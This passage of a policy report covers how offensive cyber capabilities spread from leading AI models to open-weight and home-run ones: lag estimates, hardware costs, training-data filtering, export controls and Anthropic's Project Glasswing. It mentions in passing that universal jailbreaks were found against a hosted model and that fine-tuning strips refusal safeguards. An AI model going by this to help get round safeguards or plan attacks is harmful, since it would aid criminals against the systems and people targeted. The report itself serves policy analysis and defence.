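For misuse, a general score matters less than skill at the dangerous task. In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with hosted ones on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a data analyst might manage to what takes an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The better open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier.

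AISI also tested the models on longer simulated attacks. One has 32 steps on a network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations, and a model may get stuck because it can't plan far enough ahead rather than because it can't hack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

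AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. A newer estimate, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to 16 October 2026, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The two organisations use different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't mean the gap grew over the summer. The gap in general ability shows no clear trend either. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, and the forum post found that the gap had been growing since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025.

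A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026), yaroslavvb noted that GLM-5.2 had matched the general score of a hosted model released only 3.4 months earlier. It scored 51, while the best hosted model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest American hosted models.

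All these measurements describe abilities that open-weight models already have, so they can't show how long the next ability will take to reach those models. Past waits have varied. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

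GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network in November 2026. If AISI's lag doesn't change, a model that anyone can download would do the same between roughly March and June 2027. If the 8 to 10 months for private tests is a better guide, it would happen between July and September 2027.

### Until it runs at home

In its most recent estimate for home computers, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500, and Epoch AI counted models with up to 40 billion parameters as small enough to run on it.

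One of Epoch's comparisons uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% in July 2025. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests, so the lag in practice may be longer. None of its four measures involves anything like a 32-step network attack, and AISI found that open-weight models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

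A more recent article, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), examined what the most expensive MacBook Pro could run. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026, while the score of the best model that fitted on it rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis' index. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The progress was real, though, and nearly all of it came from better models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, with only 27 billion parameters, scored 46.

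In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that an RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2 matched hosted models from February 2026 on AISI's short tasks, so that level of capability would take almost two years to get from a company's servers to such a card. That fits Toner's estimate of a couple of years better than Epoch's 6 to 12 months.

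By Epoch's estimate, a model capable of Astra's break-in would first run on home hardware between May and November 2027. Osman's figure of 18 months, counted from the release of a matching open-weight model, would put this in late 2028 or early 2029. The later dates seem more likely, because Epoch's estimate is based on short questions, while breaking into a network takes long, methodical work.

### A model you can download but not run

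A very large model won't fit on an ordinary computer, even if its weights are published. Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters. Users can shrink a model by rounding its weights (quantisation), commonly from 16 bits each to 4. At 4 bits, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A user would need 59 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each to hold the weights, plus memory for the text the model is working on.

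If its weights were rounded further, to 2 bits each, K3 would still need 30 such cards, and its answers would get worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the usual loss from rounding even to 4 bits at one to three points on the index.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Intelligibberish's *Open Weight LLM Showdown Week 16* (2026) lists Kimi K2.6 as having a trillion parameters and using 32 billion at a time. This makes the model much faster, but the selection changes with each token, so all the weights have to stay available. The blog classes K2.6 as "server only".

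A determined group could still afford the hardware. K3 would fit on 44 RTX 5090s, which have 32 gigabytes each. At Epoch's 2025 price, the cards would cost about $110,000, and the group would also need machines to hold them and someone who could make them work together. The total would be far too much for most hobbyists but not for a criminal gang or a well-funded cult.

Most people wouldn't buy the cards. They could rent a server and load their own copy of the weights, or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' advertised prices. On 29 October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the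 fixes.

The other way to get around the memory problem is to distill the large model into a smaller one. The smaller model may keep much of a particular skill while losing knowledge of other subjects, which may not matter to an attacker who needs only that skill.

### One answer or a thousand agents

How much hardware a person needs also depends on what they want to do. Someone who wants advice on growing a virus might need a few hundred long answers, which a model running on a single gaming graphics card could generate overnight. Attacking thousands of companies at once requires many copies of a model running for weeks.

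Intelligibberish reports that Qwen 3.6 27B generates 30 to 40 tokens per second on an RTX 4090, or about three million tokens a day. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at its simulated attack. Much of that is probably text the model reads, which is faster than writing, but one card might still need days or weeks for an attempt. A hundred agents working around the clock would need a small data centre.

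Rented computing may also become harder to get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of hardware to produce them. A shortage would limit large automated campaigns more than it would limit a lone bioterrorist, who needs very little computing once he has a capable model.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

If nobody published a suitable model, a group would have to train its own. Training gets cheaper every year, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how this affects the gap between large and small developers.

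They describe training as converting money into calculations, and then calculations into model performance. Better chips improve the first conversion, and better training methods improve the second. The performance a developer can reach therefore depends on how much it spends and how efficient both conversions are at the time.

Greater efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the *access effect*). It also lets a given budget buy a better model (the *performance effect*). Suppose a university has $1 million for training and a large company has $1 billion. In a few years the university may be able to build what the company can build today, but the company will have used the same improvements to build something better.

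Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous abilities first, and that those abilities will then spread. The leaders' advantage may grow, because they have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their best methods secret. The advantage shrinks when performance nears the maximum possible. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can hardly do better.

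This supports Toner's distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. The leading companies could also use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt this would work everywhere, since in biotechnology an attacker may keep the advantage even against a defender with a better model. Toner thinks it can work to some extent in some cases, as one part of preparing for capabilities to spread.

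### A formula for the delay

A simple formula describes the access effect. If training a model with some ability costs C₀ today, and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, then after t years it costs

C(t) = C₀ / k^t

Rearranging this gives the time until the cost reaches a budget B:

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(k)

Suppose a capability costs $100 million today and a group has $1 million. If the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, it will be about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three and $1.2 million after four. The group can afford it after about 4.2 years. A group with only $10,000 would wait twice as long, because its budget is another hundred times smaller.

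| Yearly fall in cost (k) | Time until $1 million is enough | Time until $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Older evidence supports a k between 3 and 4. Pilz and colleagues report that the price of a given amount of AI computing halved about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed to recognise images every nine months. Together, these cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. They also cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8 times a year. The tenfold, two-year fall in the cost of matching GPT-3 gives a k of 3.2.

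*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given test result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so a k of 6 is near the low end of its range. But this is the price of using a model, which competition can push down even if training costs stay the same. It's a better guide to what an attacker pays for tokens than to the cost of training.

The highest figure, from the forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, is an estimate of how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. A commenter pointed out that training used to be a good measure of the total cost, but reasoning models do more of their computing each time someone uses them. A model may therefore cost less to train but more to run.

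Epoch's estimates of training computing suggest that k depends heavily on which models one compares. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B came out 13 months after GPT-4 was first released, scored about the same on the ECI as GPT-4's June 2023 version, and used a ninth of the computing. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it, and used about an eleventh of the computing. Epoch calls its figures for Mixtral and GPT-5 speculative. Also, a developer that wants the best model in the world has less reason to economise than one that wants to match it cheaply.

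For most would-be attackers, the exact value of k matters less than whether someone publishes the weights. Even with k at 60, the group with $1 million waits about 13 months to train its own model. If open-weight models stay 4 to 10 months behind, the group can download a model with the same ability sooner and pay nothing for the training. The formula is most useful for estimating how long an ability would stay scarce if every developer that had it agreed not to publish the weights.

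### What would change the delays

The wait for public weights depends heavily on the choices of a few companies. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models partly for commercial reasons, and any of them could stop, as Alibaba has with its largest Qwen models. China has drafted limits on exporting models, which could have the same effect. A leading developer could end the wait at once by publishing its best model, as could a thief who leaked the weights.

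Useful imitations of leading models have become more common. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If customers will pay for models like these, the developers can afford to train better ones, but may also become more reluctant to give them away.

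Developers can sometimes add a dangerous skill without training a new base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. Other people also have GLM-5.2's weights, so a group with enough skill and computing power could try something similar for much less than it would cost to train a model from scratch.

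Memory is the main obstacle to running more capable models on home computers. If Apple or Nvidia sold consumer machines with several times as much memory, larger models would fit on them immediately. Otherwise, progress will depend on how much ability developers can fit into 30 or 40 billion parameters. Nobody knows the limit, and it may be lower for skills that require a lot of specialised knowledge than for reasoning or programming.

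## What can still be restricted once models can be downloaded

Until the largest models fit on home computers, most people who download one will have to run it on a rented server, whose owner can ask who they are. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a developer has published its weights, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning inputs or services that are scarce, hard to replace and visible enough to control. Rented servers, chips and the materials for a biological weapon may qualify, though it is easiest to act before the weights are public.

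### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Before publishing a model, a developer can test it for dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish, so one company could release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta released the weights of its most advanced models that year without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish advanced models only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

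A developer whose model fails such a test can keep it private or try to make it less dangerous. Training it to refuse certain questions won't help much, since users can undo that training. The developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all the text. For the others, the researchers removed documents that might teach a model about biological weapons.

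A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". These made up about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The strictest filter discarded them all. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which roughly halved the amount discarded from that stage. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

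The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless by itself. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. In a harder version, where the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall.

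The most important test for an open-weight model was whether someone could restore the missing knowledge. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted relearning well for up to 10,000 steps of training on text about the missing subjects. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the best alternative safeguards.

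O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps isn't many, and that someone who can run a hundred could cheaply run thousands more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. A trained virologist could probably assemble better material, but would also need the model less.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied along with a question. A second safeguard reduced this, but no combination of safeguards withstood the strongest attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for such information could also read it without a model. That is less reassuring with a more capable model, which could explain a technical paper to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand it.

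These models were also very small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a model of that size might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it did learn. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future research.

Filtering training data seems best suited to precise knowledge that appears in few documents. It has worked less well against toxic language, perhaps because a model can be offensive without specialised facts. In biology, filtering could delay amateurs considerably with little effect on most users, though vaccine researchers would get a less useful model. But one capable model without the filtering would end the delay.

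### China's draft export rules

Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so the Chinese government has unusual power over what people elsewhere can download. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Three months later, his government proposed new limits on exports.

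China's draft export controls of 16 October cover 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that China would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The bans would cover certain tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data".

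Under China's proposed export controls, the most capable general models would need a licence. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists three thresholds: 10^26 computing operations, two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. A model has to meet only one of them, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the parameter threshold.

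These thresholds are much better suited to restricting the most advanced models at any given time than to restricting a fixed level of capability. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.6 × 10^25 in two years. It would then be well below the limit but just as dangerous. The leaderboard test has the same weakness, because today's best model will drop out of the top ten once ten better ones exist.

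The draft also has large exceptions. Chinese companies could still offer their best models abroad through an API, a website or an app. Weights that are already public would be exempt, and the commerce ministry promises to clear open-source technology as soon as a company files its application. Shivam quotes the analyst Alex Colville, who says it is unclear what this would mean in practice.

If clearance really is automatic, the rules may hardly delay publication. Officials would still learn which models companies planned to release, and would have a procedure they could tighten later. Thorbecke thinks, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, without doing so now. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the draft as a potential shift in China's approach when introducing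 its article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*.

The consultation closed on 15 November, but the rules aren't final. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the government has yet to determine their scope, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, calls them a proposal. One requirement has applied since 16 October. Companies must register before exporting any technology on the list, including when they license model weights to someone abroad.

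Some companies have become more cautious. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

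According to Ding and Anderson, recent Chinese models are worse at attack and better at defence. If so, the two skills are easier to separate than the usual argument about cybersecurity suggests. But the journalists cite no independent test of the changes. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for Firefox, so Z.ai's reviews didn't make the model harmless. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no method can eliminate the risk.

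These changes also come too late for older models. Ding and Anderson report that in October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Neither export rules that exempt published weights nor safer new models will stop the next such attack. The hackers might have managed with other tools, so the finding doesn't show how much harm open weights added. DeepSeek could cut the hackers off only if they were using its online service rather than running their own copies.

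### What a ban would involve

In January 2025, the Biden administration also issued a rule on exports of certain closed models' weights, but *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models with public weights. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would look like and whether a government could implement it. The simplest version would forbid domestic companies from publishing models above some level of ability. A government could probably enforce this, because few companies can train such models and a public release is hard to hide.

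But an American ban of this kind wouldn't apply to Moonshot or Mistral. To keep their models out, the government would also have to stop American websites from offering the files and American companies from running them. Even then, people could keep copies they already had or get new ones from abroad, and finding those would mean searching private computers. A joint ban by the United States and China would cover most of the leading publishers, but not Mistral, which is in France.

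Meyers and his co-authors also ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Countries without a leading AI company would probably lose the most, because open weights let them run a capable model without another government's permission.

Even the simplest ban might face legal problems in American courts. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. A law with a precise test, a short deadline and a right of appeal would be more likely to be upheld than the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged. The test would be the hardest part to write, since no single measurement shows that a model is dangerous.

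### Download sites and rented servers

A government could order a site such as Hugging Face to remove a model. This would make the model harder to find, but other copies of a popular model would probably survive. Meta couldn't recall LLaMA after it leaked in 2023. File size is more of an obstacle than it was for the program that decrypted DVDs. Even a compressed copy of K3 takes about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, which may put off someone who is only curious.

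A government could also pressure companies that run open-weight models for customers. Lawfare, a website about national security law, reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which would restrict the company's trade with the United States.

Such liability would affect many legitimate users. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models. Attackers, meanwhile, could use a host in another country.

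It might be better to have these companies check their customers. A company that runs K3 for others can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, much as Anthropic can with Claude. Some advantages of structured access therefore remain after a model is published, but only when people use such a service. Someone who rents bare servers and loads their own copy avoids the filters, though the server company may still know who is paying.

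The United States introduced customer checks for rented computing in November 2026. Its rules already kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the new rule should stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

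The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

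National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

These checks could slow down a Chinese developer. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A company could rent smaller amounts of computing power from several data centres, but would find it hard to train one large model that way. The limit would not stop a criminal gang from running K3, because the compressed weights fit on 18 H100s.

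WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also raises doubts about the government's legal authority to restrict remote access. BIS had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to give it control over remote access.

To catch criminals, governments would have to require identity checks for much smaller rentals. This would inconvenience universities and startups, and an attacker could use a front company or a provider in a country without such rules. The checks would still deter people who didn't want to give their names, and would help police trace some of the others.

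### Chips and where they are

Export controls on chips can do little to stop someone who already has a model and the hardware to run it, and they don't prevent a person in Ohio from buying 44 gaming graphics cards. They may still delay the next open-weight model, because a Chinese company that is short of chips takes longer to train one.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet AISI estimates that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in hacking in the summer of 2026. The gap might have been smaller without the export controls, but nobody can directly measure how much delay they have caused.

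American policy has also changed repeatedly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS had refused licences by default, but would now consider each application individually. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the amount shipped to US customers, and requires buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access. In May, BIS clarified that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too, according to Quartz (2026).

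Some chips still get past export controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia B300 chips were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, which is meant to make smuggling harder.

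Location checks could reveal that a chip bought for Malaysia had ended up in China. They would miss a Chinese company renting a chip that stayed in Malaysia, so checks on customers would be needed too. Neither kind of check would show what the chip was computing.

Chatham House thinks export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because AI progress no longer depends so heavily on hardware. Just Security also doubts that these controls can determine who leads in AI, but says they may buy time and make it harder for a rival to reach the frontier. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing governments and large companies than at keeping an existing capability from criminals.

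### Materials for an attack

A terrorist with an excellent model still has to obtain a virus, or make it from DNA and other supplies, and then handle it without killing himself. Controls on those materials therefore still work after a model is public. Screening DNA orders is little burden to most honest customers, because few of them need sequences from dangerous viruses, but the MIT test in 2023 showed that a disguised order could easily get through.

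Better screening would also make filtering more useful. If filtered models stopped 80% of would-be attackers from learning what they needed, and suppliers caught 80% of the rest, only 4% would get past both. The real figure would be higher, because an attacker skilled enough to do without the model's help is also more likely to know how to get the materials. Together, filtering and screening could prevent an amateur from carrying out an attack, but they would at best delay an expert, and an expert with access to a government laboratory might avoid both.

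Cyberattacks need no comparable ingredient. The attacker needs a computer, which is too common to control, and a target with an unrepaired flaw. Once a capable model is public, repairing the flaw does more to prevent the attack than trying to control who has the model.

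## Who gets early access, who decides, and what it has achieved

Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its best hacking model so that flaws could be repaired before attackers exploited them. It announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to put it on general sale. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government had restricted several more models, limiting either who could use them or what they would do. The results provide some evidence on whether a head start helps defenders, and somewhat more on the problems with choosing who gets one.

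### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners for the programme of the same name, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to Mythos Preview. They could use it to look for flaws in their own and open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

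Anthropic said the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a program for handling video, where automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

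On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. They included power, water and healthcare providers, sectors that Anthropic said the first group hadn't represented well. Waterworks and power stations run some of the oldest software, so their defenders probably needed the most time, but they started eight weeks after Apple and Google.

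Even 200 partners is a small number compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected would need the most advanced tools. In August, Anthropic responded by giving more people the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a suggested patch or a warning, with no way for users to ask for an exploit.

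### Finding flaws and fixing them

Mythos Preview found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

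Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Experts, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated.

Three incomplete counts give some idea of how far the repairs have got.

| Flaws counted | Number | Repairs |
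|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| All flaws that it had reported to them by about the start of September | About 2,500 | 202 or 421 |
| Flaws that some partners and Anthropic had verified by October | About 134,500 | More than 9,300 patches |

Anthropic gave several explanations for the low number in May. Maintainers normally have 90 days to repair a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, but many were overloaded.

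The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He examined the public ledger of Anthropic's open-source findings. The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard reported 421, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

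By then, Claude models had produced 26,153 findings in all, and about a tenth had reached a maintainer. At that pace, the rest would take almost four years to reach one, though many will turn out to be trivial or wrong.

The October figures are larger because they include the partners' own software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scans found 5,500 more. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. The patch count in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* works out to about one patch for every 14 flaws.

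That ratio isn't a reliable repair rate, since one patch can fix several flaws. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the partners' data came from just 33 reports, and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check this. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that the company was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

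Repairs went faster when companies owned the code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This suggests that a lack of people is holding back open-source security more than a lack of access to Mythos. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to help, but it provides Claude credits, which maintainers can use to draft patches, and doesn't pay them to review those patches.

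### Getting patches to users

Anthropic says the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks on average to patch. That excludes the time users take to install the patch, for which Anthropic gives no figure. Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a patch appears before describing the flaw publicly. But attackers can study the patch to locate the flaw, and GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox fixes into exploits before users received them.

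Attackers are also getting faster. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites VulnCheck figures showing that attackers took a median of 80 days to exploit a newly published flaw in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. CrowdStrike found that when attackers use published demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation happens within 48 hours of the code's release.

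Installing patches in a hurry has its own risks. Over six days in November, Microsoft's office software failed for almost 24 hours, American air traffic controllers stopped all departures for more than four hours, and customers of two large banks couldn't reach their money. The NSA's classified internal network also went down. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* reproduces a post by Nicole Perlroth, a prominent cybersecurity writer, who argued that AI is finding so many flaws that companies have to rush out repairs, which then break things.

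Only the NSA failure has been publicly linked to AI. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that, according to the director of national intelligence, the agency was installing patches for a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. Microsoft blamed a bug in a July update, and the transport secretary blamed a contractor replacing old wiring. Perlroth herself accepted that faulty updates probably caused most of the trouble.

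Governments haven't used the time well either. Mother Jones reports that the main American cybersecurity agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, and that his administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million.

### Did defenders gain?

Glasswing's partners found and repaired many flaws. It is much harder to tell whether early access made them safer, because nobody knows what similar organisations would have achieved with the models already on sale.

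Mozilla's results are the closest thing to a comparison between Mythos Preview and an ordinary model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But these were different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Booz Allen, a contractor to the US government, says one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The company says similar reviews used to take a larger team several months, but it doesn't say how long one analyst would have needed with an ordinary model.

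Organisations were finding more flaws in 2026, whether or not they had access to Mythos. Lichtenberg cites a count of 89,849 published vulnerabilities from January to October, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The records don't show which ones AI helped to find. There was hardly any increase in the number that needed urgent patching because attackers were exploiting them or probably would. Many of the extra flaws may therefore have posed little danger, or defenders may have repaired the worst ones in time.

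Anthropic chose partners with important software and required later ones to meet its security standards, so most of them probably had better security teams than the average company. Their success is weak evidence of how a small hospital would manage with the same model.

Anthropic could have collected better evidence in June, when it was about to admit 150 organisations. It could have randomly chosen half of them to start a month before the rest, and outside testers could then have tried to break into both groups' systems. The delay would have disadvantaged the half that waited, but all 150 had already been waiting since April.

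### How long the head start lasted

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI needed less time. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text. Sol went on general sale on 9 July, three months after Glasswing began.

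Criminals still had to get past Sol's safeguards, but AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before Sol's launch. The head start over skilled attackers was therefore probably about three months, and longer over people who depend on open-weight models. Three months is enough time to fix a flaw that takes two weeks to patch if someone tells the maintainer about it, but nobody had told maintainers about most of the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software.

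### The government steps in

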